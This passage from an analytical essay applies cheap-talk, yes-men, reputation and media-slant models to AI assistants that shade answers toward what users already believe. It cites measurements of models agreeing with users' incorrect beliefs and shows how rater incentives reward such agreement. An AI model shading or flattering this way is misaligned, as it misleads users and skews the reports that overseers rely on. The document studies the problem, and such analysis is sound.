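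Gordon (2011), in *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, solves the same game for a state between 0 and 1, with a parameter b equal to λ/2. The maximum number of intervals in that solution matches the formula. Four intervals are possible only if λ is below 0.25, three only if it is below 0.5, and two for every λ below 1.

Gordon calls this kind of bias inward, because at both ends of the scale the sender prefers a less extreme action than the receiver does. With an outward bias, the sender prefers a more extreme action at both ends and so wants to exaggerate. Gordon's earlier paper, *On Infinite Cheap Talk Equilibria* (2010), showed that the number of intervals has no upper limit when the bias is outward.

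### Coarse near the prior, fine at the extremes

Two intervals are possible for every λ below 1 because the sender and receiver always agree on which direction the action should move. If the truth is higher than the receiver expected, the sender also wants a higher action, but a smaller increase than the receiver would want. Even a sender with λ = 0.9 can therefore convey "higher than you think" or "lower than you think", whereas a constant bias of ¼ on Crawford and Sobel's scale prevents all communication.

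Finer information is harder to convey, especially about states near the prior. The boundary rule makes each interval above the prior 4λt(i) shorter than the one just below it, where t(i) is the boundary between them. The pattern is mirrored below the prior. With three intervals at λ = 0.2, the middle one covers 45% of all states, and in those states the receiver learns only that the state is about what they expected.

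Communication is coarsest where the two sides agree most because senders in states farther from the prior would like the receiver to think that the truth is closer to it. They will refrain from sending a moderate message only if it moves the receiver closer to the prior than even they want, which happens when the message covers a wide range of states.

As a result, a sender who wants to shade does not always produce a shaded outcome. In the three-interval equilibrium, the receiver underreacts when the state is 0.3, choosing 0. When the state is 0.5, the sender reports "high" and the receiver chooses 0.727, which overshoots the truth. The receiver also chooses 0.727 when the state is 1, which is then too low.

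Dilmé (2022), in *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest*, derives an approximation that confirms the pattern for small biases of any shape. With a uniform prior, the square of the interval length changes with the state at a rate of eight times the bias. For the shading game, the squared length is therefore about 4λ(1 − θ²), which is largest at the prior and zero at both ends. At λ = 0.2, the approximation gives a middle interval length of 0.894 and a receiver's loss of 0.0444, compared with exact values of 0.909 and 0.0448.

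The same approach explains why shading destroys less information than a constant bias of similar size. On the scale from −1 to 1, a constant bias of 0.115 has the same average squared size as shading with λ = 0.2. Both allow three intervals, but the receiver's loss is 0.0726 under the constant bias and 0.0448 under shading. Under a constant bias the intervals grow from one end of the scale to the other, while under shading they grow only from each end to the middle.

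Dilmé also proves that reducing an inward bias on one side of the prior can make communication worse. In the worked example, suppose the sender stops shading when the truth is above the prior but still shades with λ = 0.2 when it is below. The best equilibrium still has three intervals, with boundaries at −0.714 and 0.143, but the receiver's loss rises from 0.0448 to 0.0534. The top interval was shorter than the middle one because the sender wanted to understate high states. Without that bias, the two are the same length.

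### Why more intervals can be worse

With a constant bias and a uniform prior, the sender and receiver both do better with more intervals, but in the shading game at λ = 0.2, both do worse with four than with three. The fourth interval splits the middle of the scale at zero, which helps, but it also moves the outer boundaries from 0.455 to 0.833. The two outer messages are then very precise but rare, and the two inner ones cover five-sixths of all states.

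We therefore cannot assume that the players will settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals. Chen, Kartik and Sobel's test selects that equilibrium under a constant bias. An equilibrium passes if the sender in the lowest state would not want to prove that the state is the lowest. Gordon points out that with an inward bias, the test could apply at either end of the scale. If we apply it at both ends, it rules out equilibria with one or two intervals at λ = 0.2 but allows those with three or four.

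Gordon's own test selects the equilibrium with three intervals. It starts from strategies slightly different from the equilibrium ones and has each side respond in turn to the other's last strategy. An equilibrium is stable if this process leads back to it. Gordon proves that in symmetric games with an inward bias, apart from borderline cases, the only stable equilibrium has one interval fewer than the maximum.

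This result also qualifies the claim that the sender can always convey direction. For λ above ½, the maximum is two intervals, so only babbling is stable. Suppose λ = 0.6 and the boundary moves slightly, from 0 to 0.01. The receiver responds with actions of −0.495 and 0.505, whose midpoint is 0.005. The sender is indifferent between these actions in state 0.0125, so the boundary moves further from zero. Its distance from zero grows by a quarter each round until one message covers the whole scale. The two-interval equilibrium exists, but players who learn by trial and error would probably not stay in it.

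A receiver who can limit the sender to two messages may still want to do so. *Confidence and competence in communication* (Kawamura, 2015) arrives at the same game by assuming an underconfident adviser, who trusts their own information less than the receiver does and so wants the receiver to react less to it. In an example equivalent to λ = 0.45, the middle one of three intervals covers 83% of states. On a scale from 0 to 1, the receiver's loss is 0.0483 with three intervals and 0.0208 with two. This receiver would do better to ask "higher or lower?" than to offer "about the same" as a third option.

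Kawamura also reports that the sender in this example prefers three intervals. That appears to be an arithmetic error, because the paper's payoff formula gives the sender a loss of 0.0798 with three intervals and 0.0771 with two.

### When the sender would rather say nothing

With a constant bias, the sender's average loss is the receiver's loss plus b², as Wolitzky notes, so the two sides always agree about which equilibrium is better. In the shading game the relation is

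sender's loss = (1 − 2λ) × receiver's loss + λ²/3

When λ is below ½, both sides benefit from better communication, though the sender benefits less than the receiver. Above ½, the first term changes sign, and the sender is worse off whenever the receiver learns something. At λ = 0.6, moving from babbling to two intervals cuts the receiver's loss from 0.333 to 0.083 but raises the sender's from 0.053 to 0.103.

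Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, found this conflict in a study of firms, regulators and politics. They showed that when the two parties disagree enough, introducing communication benefits the decision maker and hurts the informed party. They suggested that this might help explain legal limits on the information that decision makers can demand.

The threshold is also λ = ½ for a sender who can commit to a reporting policy in advance. *Strategic Gaussian Signaling under Linear Sensitivity Mismatch* (Munif, Varma and Lasaulce, 2026) studies a sender who wants the receiver to act on a scaled version of the state. In terms of λ, the paper proves that this sender reveals everything if λ is below ½ and nothing if it is above. The intuition is that full disclosure brings the action closer to the sender's ideal than no disclosure when λ is below ½, because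 the action misses that ideal by λ times the distance between the truth and the prior if the receiver learns the truth, and by (1 − λ) times that distance if the receiver learns nothing.

A company that commits to a policy through training would choose an honest assistant if its preference for agreement were moderate, but one that tells users only what they already believe if that preference were strong. If the company instead had a constant bias b, it would choose the honest assistant however large b was.

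### Zero average error

A receiver who knows the sender's strategy is right on average, whatever form the bias takes, because after each message the receiver chooses the average of the states in which the sender would send that message.

With proportional shading, a user who takes every answer at face value makes an error of −λ(θ − μ), which is negative when the truth is above the prior and positive when it is below. These errors average zero if the user's expectations are right on average. Under a constant bias, the same user would be wrong by b on average.

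An evaluator who only averaged an assistant's signed errors over many questions would detect a constant bias but could miss shading entirely, because shading errors cancel when users' expectations are right on average. They don't cancel when those expectations are wrong on average. If users expect 40 on average and the truth averages 60, shading with λ = 0.2 makes the answers too low by 4 on average. To detect shading, the evaluator needs to check whether the error grows with the distance between the truth and the user's expectation.

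### Undoing a known rule

Suppose now that an assistant shades mechanically, reporting r = (1 − λ)θ + λμ however users interpret the answer. A user who knows λ can then recover the truth:

θ = (r − λμ)/(1 − λ)

For example, a user who expects 40 and hears 56 from an assistant with λ = 0.2 can calculate the assistant's actual assessment as (56 − 8)/0.8 = 60, so the shading doesn't leave this user worse off. In Cheng and Reshidi's model the reporting policy is likewise public and strictly increasing, so a user who knew that an answer came from the less reliable model could work back to its actual assessment. But their user doesn't know which model is answering, so cannot be sure the correction is needed.

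The correction also depends on knowing λ. If λ were 0.5, the same answer of 56 would imply a truth of 72. Small mistakes matter more as λ approaches 1. At λ = 0.9, an answer off by one point shifts the corrected estimate by ten.

A strategic sender, like the adviser on commission, would respond to the correction by biasing its report further. If the truth is 60 and the user corrects a report of 56 to 60, a sender who wants the user to believe 56 will report 52.8.

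### When the sender does not know the user's view

A constant bias works the same way whether or not the sender knows what the receiver believes, but a fixed push toward the user's side requires the sender to know which side that is. Suppose the sender cannot tell enthusiasts from skeptics, and both groups start from the same beliefs about the evidence and so respond to messages alike. With squared losses, the sender acts on the average of the two possible pushes. If the groups are equally common, the pushes cancel and full honesty becomes an equilibrium. If three-quarters of users are enthusiasts and the push is 0.12, the sender behaves as if it had a constant bias of 0.06 toward the enthusiasts' side, so skeptics receive answers slanted against their view.

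A shading sender shades toward its best guess of the user's prior mean μ, rather than toward μ itself. An assistant that knows nothing about the user would shade toward a typical user's view, which for some people means away from their own. If a skeptic tests the assistant by phrasing a question as an enthusiast would, the assistant will shade its answer toward the enthusiast's view.

The full game is harder to solve in this case because people with different priors draw different conclusions from the same vague message. The sender then has to choose a message without knowing exactly what action it will produce.

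### Honest differences of opinion

An answer close to the user's view may also reflect an honest judgment. Suppose new evidence points to 80, the user expects 40, and the assistant answers 60. If the evidence is noisy and the user's expectation is well founded, 60 may be the right estimate given both. If the evidence is conclusive, the same answer is shaded halfway toward the user's expectation, with λ = 0.5. In Cheng and Reshidi's notation, an honest estimate moves a fraction β of the way from the prior to the evidence, and a shaded one moves (1 − λ)β of the way. A researcher who sees only the answers can estimate the product (1 − λ)β, but needs separate information about how reliable the evidence is to estimate λ.

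Adviser and client may also start from different priors. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies an adviser who has the same preferences as the decision maker but openly disagrees about the likely state. Suppose the client expects 40, the adviser expects 70, and both give equal weight to their prior and to new evidence. If the evidence points to 60, the client should conclude 50 and the adviser 65. The gap is 15 whatever the evidence, so for this client the disagreement works like a constant bias. But it pushes the client away from their own opinion and toward the adviser's, which is the opposite of sycophancy. It would also disappear if the evidence were conclusive, whereas a preference for agreeing with the client would remain.

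Che and Kartik's adviser can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. In equilibrium, the adviser hides findings that contradict their own opinion. The decision maker anticipates this and leans against the adviser's view when the adviser reports nothing.

Despite the lost information, Che and Kartik find that a decision maker should choose an adviser with at least a slightly different opinion, because such an adviser works harder to find evidence. The adviser wants to avoid the suspicion that silence creates, and also expects the evidence to be persuasive. In the example, the adviser expects the evidence to point to 70 on average, and so to move the client from 40 to 55. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) generalize this point in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. Roughly, when two people have different priors, each expects better information to bring the other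 closer to their own prior.

A sender who shares the receiver's prior has no such hope, because neither expects the evidence to move the receiver in any particular direction. Shading also reduces the sender's gain from learning the truth. If the sender in the worked example could learn the state and pass it on in full, the receiver's loss would fall by 0.333. The sender's own loss would fall by only (1 − 2λ) times as much, or 0.2 at λ = 0.2. A sender with a constant bias would gain the full 0.333. A preference for agreement can therefore weaken an adviser's reasons to investigate as well as to report what they find.

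## Yes-men: advisers judged by someone with an opinion

The model in the previous section assumed that the shading sender wanted to keep the receiver near the prior. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains why a worker with no such preference might still lean toward a manager's opinion. The worker wants to be paid, the firm wants accurate information, and conformity arises from how the firm has to judge the worker's performance.

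### How pay can create yes-men

Suppose a manager wants to know θ, such as the likely sales of a new product, and asks a worker to investigate. Harder work produces a more accurate finding, but the manager can't see how hard the worker tried. If the true figure came out soon enough, the manager could pay a bonus for accuracy. Prendergast's theory concerns jobs where this is impossible and pay has to depend on the manager's own judgment.

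The manager also has a rough estimate of θ. Careful work tends to bring the worker's finding closer to θ, and so, on average, closer to the manager's estimate. Paying the worker for a report close to that estimate therefore rewards effort, even though nobody ever observes θ.

A problem arises when the worker can learn something about the manager's estimate. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, notes that effort spent on learning what the manager thinks may then bring the worker a large reward, although that effort is wasted for a manager who wants to know θ. The worker now does best to report a forecast of the manager's opinion, and the worker's own finding matters only as a clue to that opinion.

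A yes-man's pay depends on what they say, whether or not the manager believes it, while Crawford and Sobel's adviser cares about what the client does and chooses words to influence it. A manager who learns to discount the yes-man's report therefore doesn't set off the further round of bias that we saw with the adviser on commission.

### How much weight the hint gets

A simplified example with normally distributed errors shows the size of the effect. The worker's finding is s, the manager's estimate is m, and the worker also has a hint, h, about the manager's estimate:

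s = θ + worker's error

m = θ + manager's error

h = m + noise

The two errors and the noise are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The prior is diffuse, meaning neither person had any useful idea of θ beforehand.

The worker now forecasts m. The finding differs from m by the worker's error and the manager's error, so its variance as a guide to m is 2. The hint differs from m only by the noise, so its variance is 1. The best forecast weights each guide by the inverse of its variance, which gives the hint 1/(1 + ½) = 2/3:

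r = ⅓s + ⅔h

If the finding is 60 and the hint is 40, the worker reports 46.7. The same report is best whether pay falls gradually with the distance from m or the worker earns a reward for being close enough. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) describes Prendergast's scheme as the second kind.

Some of this movement toward the manager is justified, because the manager's estimate is evidence about θ. As a guide to θ, the hint has a variance of 2 and the finding has a variance of 1, so an honest worker would give the hint a weight of 1/3 and estimate θ at 53.3. Only the further move from 53.3 to 46.7 is sycophancy in the sense used here.

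A manager who knows the rule can partly undo the lean. Since h is m plus noise, the manager can calculate 3r − 2m, which equals s plus twice the noise. This estimate has a variance of 5, compared with 1 for the worker's original finding. In the previous section, a user who knew the shading weight could recover the truth exactly, but this manager can't remove the noise without knowing what hint the worker received.

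If v is the variance of the noise, the hint has a weight of 2/(2 + v) in the worker's report and 1/(2 + v) in an honest estimate. The last column of the table gives the variance of the error that remains after the manager combines the corrected report with m. Without a report, that variance would be 1.

| Noise in the hint (v) | Weight on the hint in the report | Honest weight | Manager's remaining error |
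|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| 0 (exact hint) | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With an exact hint, the worker simply repeats the manager's opinion and the manager learns nothing.

### Weaker incentives and more centralized decisions

A good hint also reduces the reward for working hard. Suppose pay falls with the squared distance between r and m, and extra effort would cut the variance of the worker's finding from 2 to 1. Without a hint, the effort reduces the average squared distance from 3 to 2. With the hint in the example, it reduces it from 0.75 to 0.67, so the worker gains a twelfth as much, and would gain nothing if the hint were exact.

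Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay so that its workers report honestly. A worker on a flat wage has no reason to distort the report, but also no reason to try hard. In the example, the manager receives a finding with a variance of 5 under the bonus, so a flat wage gives the manager better information if a finding made with little effort has a variance below 5. Prendergast's inefficiencies arise even when workers don't mind risk, although economists often explain weak incentives by workers' dislike of it.

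Prendergast also concludes that conformity is likely to make decisions more centralized, and the example suggests one reason. If the worker reported s honestly, the manager would give it the same weight as their own estimate. With the yes-man's report, the weight on s falls from a half to a sixth, so the decision rests mostly on what the manager already thought.

Prendergast and Topel study supervisors who reward their favorites in *Favoritism in Organizations*. The firm could monitor the supervisors' decisions directly, but one danger is that this, too, creates yes-men. Prendergast and Topel argue that firms are likely to respond indirectly, by making pay less sensitive to performance and allocating rewards through bureaucratic rules.

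Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that firms must choose between effort and honesty. They show that a suitably designed "integrity contract" can get both, with no loss of efficiency. The worked example suggests how. Suppose the worker states s and h separately, and the firm calculates ⅓s + ⅔h and bases pay on how far the result is from m. The worker can't gain by misstating either number, and the manager learns s exactly. To restore the incentive to work, the firm would have to make the bonus about twelve times as steep. The arrangement still fails when the hint is exact, because the finding then has no effect on pay.

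The theory implies that managers should keep their opinions to themselves until the report is in. *Why Yes Men* objects that real bosses of yes-men usually make their views clear. The post suggests that such bosses want to display dominance, or that they have bosses of their own who think less of managers whose subordinates disagree with them. If so, the boss benefits directly from agreement, and conformity is not just an unwanted side effect of measuring effort.

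Managers may also share their views because this helps the worker. In de Bettignies and Zabojnik's model, the worker's reward depends on how close the manager's final estimate is to the truth, so the worker has no reason to flatter. Sharing the manager's information saves the worker from rediscovering it, but also tempts the worker to rely on it and do less. The manager therefore sometimes gains by pretending to know nothing, and is more tempted to do so when the information is more precise.

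### Raters in the manager's place

A person who rates an assistant's answers is often in the position of Prendergast's manager. The rater wants to reward accuracy but may be unable to check the facts. Suppose the rater's own belief is m, with an error variance of 1, and an answer gives the figure r. If the rater learns nothing from the answer itself, its expected squared error is

(r − m)² + 1

The rater should therefore prefer whichever answer is closer to m. If the truth is 60 and the rater believes it is 40, the rater should prefer an answer of 45 to the correct answer of 60. The rater does not have to be vain or enjoy flattery to make this choice.

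Most ratings probably combine some checking with some reliance on the rater's own belief. Let k be the weight that a score gives to actual accuracy, leaving 1 − k for closeness to m. If the model knows θ and m, the answer with the best score is

r = kθ + (1 − k)m

This is proportional shading with λ = 1 − k. The sender's mixed motives, which the previous section assumed, now result from the rater's limited ability to check.

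The formula predicts that agreement will win more often when errors are harder to spot, and it did in Sharma and colleagues' test with common misconceptions. The crowd workers in that test still usually chose the correction, so they must have either recognized many of the errors or found the explanations convincing. A rater who learns from a good explanation depends less on m than the formula assumes.

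In Prendergast's theory the worker has to guess the manager's opinion, but users often tell an assistant what they think. If the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, the prompt reveals almost exactly what the rater believes, and a rater who checks nothing would train the model to repeat it. Real models fall well short of always agreeing. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments by Wang and colleagues in which users added a statement such as "I believe the answer is X". The models agreed with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. Partial checking by raters would produce intermediate rates like these, but so would rewards for correctness from other parts of training. A model may also sometimes agree because it can't work out the right answer.

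Raters can become yes-men themselves. *Why Yes Men* notes that a boss with several employees can pay each one for giving an estimate close to the others'. Anyone who checks raters by comparing them with one another gives them a similar incentive to agree, because a rater who correctly rejects a popular misconception will look unreliable. Such checks also miss errors that most raters share, such as a common misconception. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about strain at work, which may change what many raters reward at the same time.

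### When the rater is not the user

In Prendergast's model, the manager who holds the opinion also judges the report. An AI assistant's user and rater may be different people. When they are, a stated opinion shows what the user believes but is only indirect evidence of what the rater believes.

Suppose the model knows the truth θ and the user believes μ. Let ρ be the fraction of the user's error that the rater is expected to share. If the user is 20 points too low and ρ is 0.5, for example, the rater will on average be 10 points too low. The best forecast of the rater's belief is then θ + ρ(μ − θ). If the score again gives a weight of k to actual accuracy, the answer with the best expected score uses a shading weight of

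λ = (1 − k)ρ

When users rate their own answers, ρ is 1 and the earlier result holds. When the rater's errors are unrelated to the user's, ρ is 0 and the honest answer gets the best expected score, even if the rater can't check anything. The rater's errors still add noise to the scores, but they no longer favor the user's view.

With a truth of 60, a user who believes 40 and k = 0.5, the adviser's best answer is 50 if the user does the rating and 58 if a separate rater shares a fifth of the user's error. This supports the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that separate raters weaken the bias, but such raters help much less with misconceptions that most people hold. A rater with the opposite error, perhaps from a rival political camp, makes ρ negative and rewards exaggeration.

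The formula applies only to raters who are trying to judge accuracy. Another rater might know that the user is wrong and still prefer a reply that agrees, because it seems kinder or more helpful. Prendergast's theory doesn't explain that preference.

The parallel is also weak on effort. Prendergast's firm accepts some conformity because it has to pay people to work, whereas a language model doesn't need a bonus to work on a question. The argument for a flat wage therefore doesn't carry over directly. Developers do face a similar trade-off, because a model also learns from ratings which answers are clear, relevant and useful, and it could learn less of this if they gave ratings less weight. But the model would then have less information about what people want, rather than less motivation.

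### Conformity in an experiment

*Ingratiation and Favoritism* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2012) tested whether people conform to a superior's opinion for money, and whether superiors reward them for it. Of the 500 students recruited in Lyon, 125 acted as managers and 375 as workers. Everyone first rated a painting, a piece of reggae music, a proposal for a carbon tax and a proposal to regularize illegal immigrants, on a scale from 1 to 100.

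In each round, three workers learned their manager's opinion on one of these topics and then answered two trivia questions. The manager could look at their scores and opinions before giving 10 points to one worker and 5 to each of the others. The manager earned a fixed 12 points whatever they decided. The experiment had three main versions:

- In the baseline, workers could not change their opinions.
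- In the ingratiation version, workers could change their opinions before the manager saw them. The manager knew this was possible but not who had done it.
- In the random version, workers could also change their opinions, but chance decided who got the 10 points.

The random version measures how much people conform when it can't affect their pay. The results cover cases in which the worker's first opinion differed from the manager's:

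| | Manager decides pay | Chance decides pay |
|---|---|---|
| Moved toward the manager's opinion | 56.6% | 31.6% |
| Matched it exactly | 11.2% | 4.6% |
| Average share of the gap closed | 0.42 | 0.19 |

The average in the last row leaves out workers who moved away from the manager. It corresponds to λ, since it measures how far a worker moves from their own view to the manager's. The workers had an exact hint but closed less than half the gap on average. This may be partly because lying about one's opinions is unpleasant, as workers who considered an opinion important changed it less. Nearly half of the average movement also occurred when moving could not earn them anything. If the human writing used to train language models contains similar habits, a model could learn some conformity before anyone rates its answers.

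Managers rewarded agreement. In the baseline, having the opinion closest to the manager's raised a worker's chance of the higher payment by 22 percentage points, compared with 32 points for having the best score. When workers could change their opinions, the effect of having the closest opinion fell to 10 points, while that of having the best score was 35. Managers apparently gave less weight to agreement that might be insincere, but still rewarded it.

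Robin and colleagues could classify 71 managers by what they rewarded. Of these, 20 rewarded only good scores, 22 rewarded both scores and agreement, 10 rewarded only agreement and 15 rewarded neither. The other four penalized either good scores or agreement.

These managers could see the workers' scores, so they didn't need to judge the work by whether a worker agreed with them, and a taste for reggae is unrelated to how well someone answers trivia. The experiment therefore supports a simpler explanation than Prendergast's, namely that people favor those who share their opinions. Both explanations could apply to preference training. Better fact-checking would help a rater who judges accuracy by their own beliefs, but it would do less to change the ratings of someone who simply likes agreement.

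When workers lost 1 point for changing an opinion, the share who left theirs unchanged rose from 37% to 64%. When chance decided the pay, the same penalty raised the share from 60% to 95%. Tying the managers' pay to the workers' scores made managers reward performance more, but the workers conformed as much as before. A language model faces no such penalty for adopting a user's view unless its developers build one into the training.

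In a large randomized field experiment in China, de Janvry, He and colleagues found that local civil servants tried to influence the particular person who evaluated them (*Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*). This resembles the selective behavior of the model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings.

### When disagreement looks like talent

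People may defy a superior's opinion instead of conforming to it. In *Yes-Men and No-Men*, Kim and Ryu study a person who receives an instruction that conflicts with their own evidence. The instruction contains information, which is a good reason to follow it. But if only that person knows how accurate their evidence is, they may defy the instruction to make others think the evidence is good. Kim and Ryu show that disobedience can signal high ability in equilibrium.

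Advisers with better evidence have more cause to disagree. Suppose the instruction has an error variance of 1, an able adviser's finding has a variance of 0.25, and a less able adviser's finding has a variance of 4. If each honestly combines the instruction with their own finding, the able adviser puts 80% of the weight on their finding and the less able one puts 20%. The average squared departure from the instruction is 0.8 for the able adviser and 0.2 for the less able one. An observer who can't see how good the evidence is can reasonably take a large departure as a sign of ability, which gives the less able adviser a reason to disagree more than their evidence warrants.

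Raters who judged assistants this way would reward exaggeration. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a small overall preference for agreement in public comparison data, so there is little sign that raters often do this.

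## Reputation, paying customers and selective checking

In Prendergast's theory, a worker conforms because pay depends on matching the manager's opinion. A source whose pay doesn't depend on matching anyone's opinion may still confirm what people believe, because agreement can make it look accurate, customers may enjoy agreement, and they may check an answer less carefully when it is what they expected.

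### Looking accurate by agreeing

Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that the answer to a question is A and a 20% chance that it is B. A perfect source would say A 80% of the time. A weaker source, whose findings are right 70% of the time, would say A less often if it reported them honestly:

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

Answering A is therefore a sign of quality. If the user initially thinks the source is equally likely to be perfect or weak, an answer of A raises the chance that the source is perfect to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.62), or 56%. An answer of B lowers it to 34%.

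*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) builds a theory of news outlets on this effect. An outlet that wants to look accurate has a reason to say A even when its findings point to B. But if weak outlets never said B, an answer of B would prove that an outlet was perfect, so weak outlets would want to say B too. When nobody ever learns the truth, these two incentives balance once weak outlets say A as often as perfect ones, which is 80% of the time in the example. To reach that rate, weak outlets misreport 47% of their findings for B. Their answers of A then have an 84% chance of being right, compared with 90% under honest reporting.

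Gentzkow and Shapiro show that this bias can make every participant in the market worse off. They predict less bias when consumers receive independent evidence about the truth, and find that competition between separately owned outlets can also reduce it.

In some versions of the example, independent evidence makes misreporting more common. Suppose the user always learns the truth afterwards. When a source with 90% accuracy finds evidence for B, B is 69% likely, so an honest answer has the best chance of being right. If the source's accuracy is only 70%, A is still 63% likely after the same finding, so answering A is the better bet. If this source wants the user to think it is perfectly accurate, the share of its findings for B that it misreports rises from 47% to 81%.

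Whether that counts as sycophancy depends on what the user asked. If the user asked which answer is more likely, the 70% source should say A whatever it finds. But always saying A misleads a user who wanted to know what the source found.

### When boldness looks like skill

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, study experts whose evaluators always learn the truth and compare it with the report. In their version with two possible answers, the experts do not know their own ability, and they can report honestly only if their average accuracy is at least as high as the prior probability of the more likely answer. With a prior of 80% and an average accuracy of 70%, they convey no information.

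The same pull toward the prior appears when experts give estimates. Suppose the user expects 40, the expert's finding is 80, and the two deserve equal weight, so the expert's honest estimate is 60. The evaluator expects the expert to report the raw finding, and will think more highly of the expert if the reported number turns out to be close to the truth. The expert does best to claim a finding of 60, because 60 is the expert's best estimate of the truth. A user who believes the claim will average 60 with 40 and conclude 50.

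This has the same effect as proportional shading with λ = 0.5. More generally, if an honest estimate gives the finding a weight of β, the expert's claim has a shading weight of 1 − β, so experts with weaker evidence shade more.

The direction reverses if the experts know how good their evidence is and the evaluator expects them to report their best estimates. After a finding of 80, an expert whose evidence warrants a weight of 0.9 would estimate 76, and one whose evidence warrants 0.3 would estimate 52. An estimate far from the prior mean of 40 suggests good evidence, so the expert with weaker evidence gains by exaggerating. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that this incentive exists when the prior and the errors are normally distributed.

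Gentzkow and Shapiro's result also depends on the form of the answer. Suppose the source in their example has to state the probability of A. A perfect source would say 100% or 0%, while an honest source with 70% accuracy would say 90% or 63%. To pass as perfect, the weaker source would have to overstate its certainty. An assistant that wants to look reliable may therefore conform when choosing between two options and exaggerate when giving an estimate.

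An expert would have these incentives if the evaluator expected honesty. An evaluator who understands them is not misled on average, but learns less than the expert knows. In the normal case there is always an equilibrium in which the expert reveals only whether the finding is above or below what the evaluator expected.

In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested reputational cheap talk in the laboratory. As the theory predicts, reporters were more truthful when the state was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed that reports were truthful. They also found two patterns that standard theory does not predict.

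Competition does not change how experts behave in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, even if the experts care about their reputation relative to rivals. The result requires the experts' errors to be independent, and it excludes markets in which the expert with the best reputation takes all the business. AI companies may be closer to that kind of market, since many people use only the assistant they think is best.

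### Avoiding the appearance of bias

An adviser may also want a reputation for good motives. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser who shares the decision maker's goals exactly, but whom the decision maker suspects of favoring one side. The adviser will give advice again later and wants the decision maker to trust it.

Suppose the right level of some policy is either high or low, with equal probability, and advisers' findings are right 75% of the time. The decision maker thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser is unbiased and reports honestly, and a 50% chance that the adviser always recommends "high". After learning which level was right, the decision maker puts the chance that the adviser is unbiased at:

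| Recommendation | If it was right | If it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | 43% | 20% |
| Low | 100% | 100% |

Recommending "high" damages the adviser's reputation even when "high" is correct, because biased advisers recommend it more often. An unbiased adviser whose finding points to "high" must therefore choose between giving good advice now and having influence later.

If future advice matters enough, current advice conveys no useful information. The more often unbiased advisers say "low", the less the decision maker learns from hearing it, and the more saying "high" suggests bias. Biased advisers then also lose their reason to say "high". This happens only when the current decision matters little compared with later ones, so the lost information does relatively little harm.

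Suspicion can also make biased advisers behave better, and it helps the decision maker identify them. Morris shows that either these benefits or the loss of honest advice can be larger.

Morris's adviser avoids saying what a biased adviser would say, whether or not the user disbelieves it. In the example, the decision maker has no opinion about the right level. The result would resemble sycophancy if people on each side of a political dispute suspected an assistant of favoring the other side. The assistant would then avoid giving progressives findings that sounded conservative, and vice versa.

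### Customers who like confirmation

Reputation matters in these models because people want accurate sources but can't tell which ones are accurate. Chopra, Haaland and Roth contrast this kind of explanation for media bias with one in which readers value accuracy but also like news that fits their prior beliefs.

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, analyze the second kind. A newspaper receives data d and adds a slant s, so it reports d + s. A reader who believes μ dislikes slant, but also dislikes news that contradicts that belief. The reader's utility is

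ū − χs² − φ(d + s − μ)² − P

Here ū is the basic value of reading the news, P is the price, χ measures the dislike of slant and φ measures the taste for confirmation. A newspaper with no competitors can charge whatever the reader is willing to pay, so it chooses the slant that the reader likes best. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

χs + φ(d + s − μ) = 0

and therefore

s = [φ/(χ + φ)] × (μ − d)

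The newspaper reports (1 − λ)d + λμ, with λ = φ/(χ + φ). This is proportional shading again, and the shading weight λ is now the share of the reader's total concern that goes to confirmation rather than accuracy.

If χ = 4 and φ = 1, λ is 0.2, and a reader who expects 40 when the true figure in the data is 60 gets a report of 56. An honest report would cause this reader 400 units of displeasure, all from contradicting the reader's expectation. The slanted report causes 320, including 64 from the slant, so the reader will pay 80 more for it. A reader with no taste for confirmation would get an honest report.

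Like the committed sender that Munif and colleagues studied, the newspaper chooses its slanting rule before it sees the data. That sender would be fully honest for any λ below ½, because it cares about what the receiver finally does. But the newspaper slants whenever φ is above zero, because its readers dislike text that contradicts their beliefs, even if they can work out the truth behind it.

Competition does not remove this slant. When all readers hold the same belief, two newspapers choose the same slant as a single newspaper would but charge less. When beliefs differ, competition can make the slant worse. Suppose readers' beliefs are spread evenly from 40 to 60, the data are 60 and λ = 0.2. A single newspaper slants toward the average belief, 50, and reports 58. Two competing newspapers slant toward 35 and 65, beyond any reader's belief, and report 55 and 61. They move apart because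 newspapers that differ more compete less on price.

An assistant can tailor each answer to one person, so its maker does not have to choose between audiences. Each user is then like a readership whose members all agree, and the theory predicts that the assistant will shade its answers toward that user's view, whether or not it has competitors.

Tailoring also removes a benefit of competition. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, newspapers slant by leaving facts out, as the assistant did in the fasting example. A reader can recover all the facts by reading two newspapers with opposite slants, because each prints what the other omits. Two assistants that know the same user's opinion would tend to omit the same facts.

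The theory's main assumption is that customers want confirmation enough to pay for it or to choose products that provide it. Cheng and Reshidi cite experiments in which people trusted and preferred sycophantic models, but they also offer an explanation that does not depend on this assumption.

### An answer as evidence of reliability

AI companies advertise their models' best results, such as scores on graduate-level mathematics, which are weak evidence of how well a model answers tax questions. In Cheng and Reshidi's theory, a user who asks a tax question therefore learns something from the answer about both tax and the model's reliability on tax.

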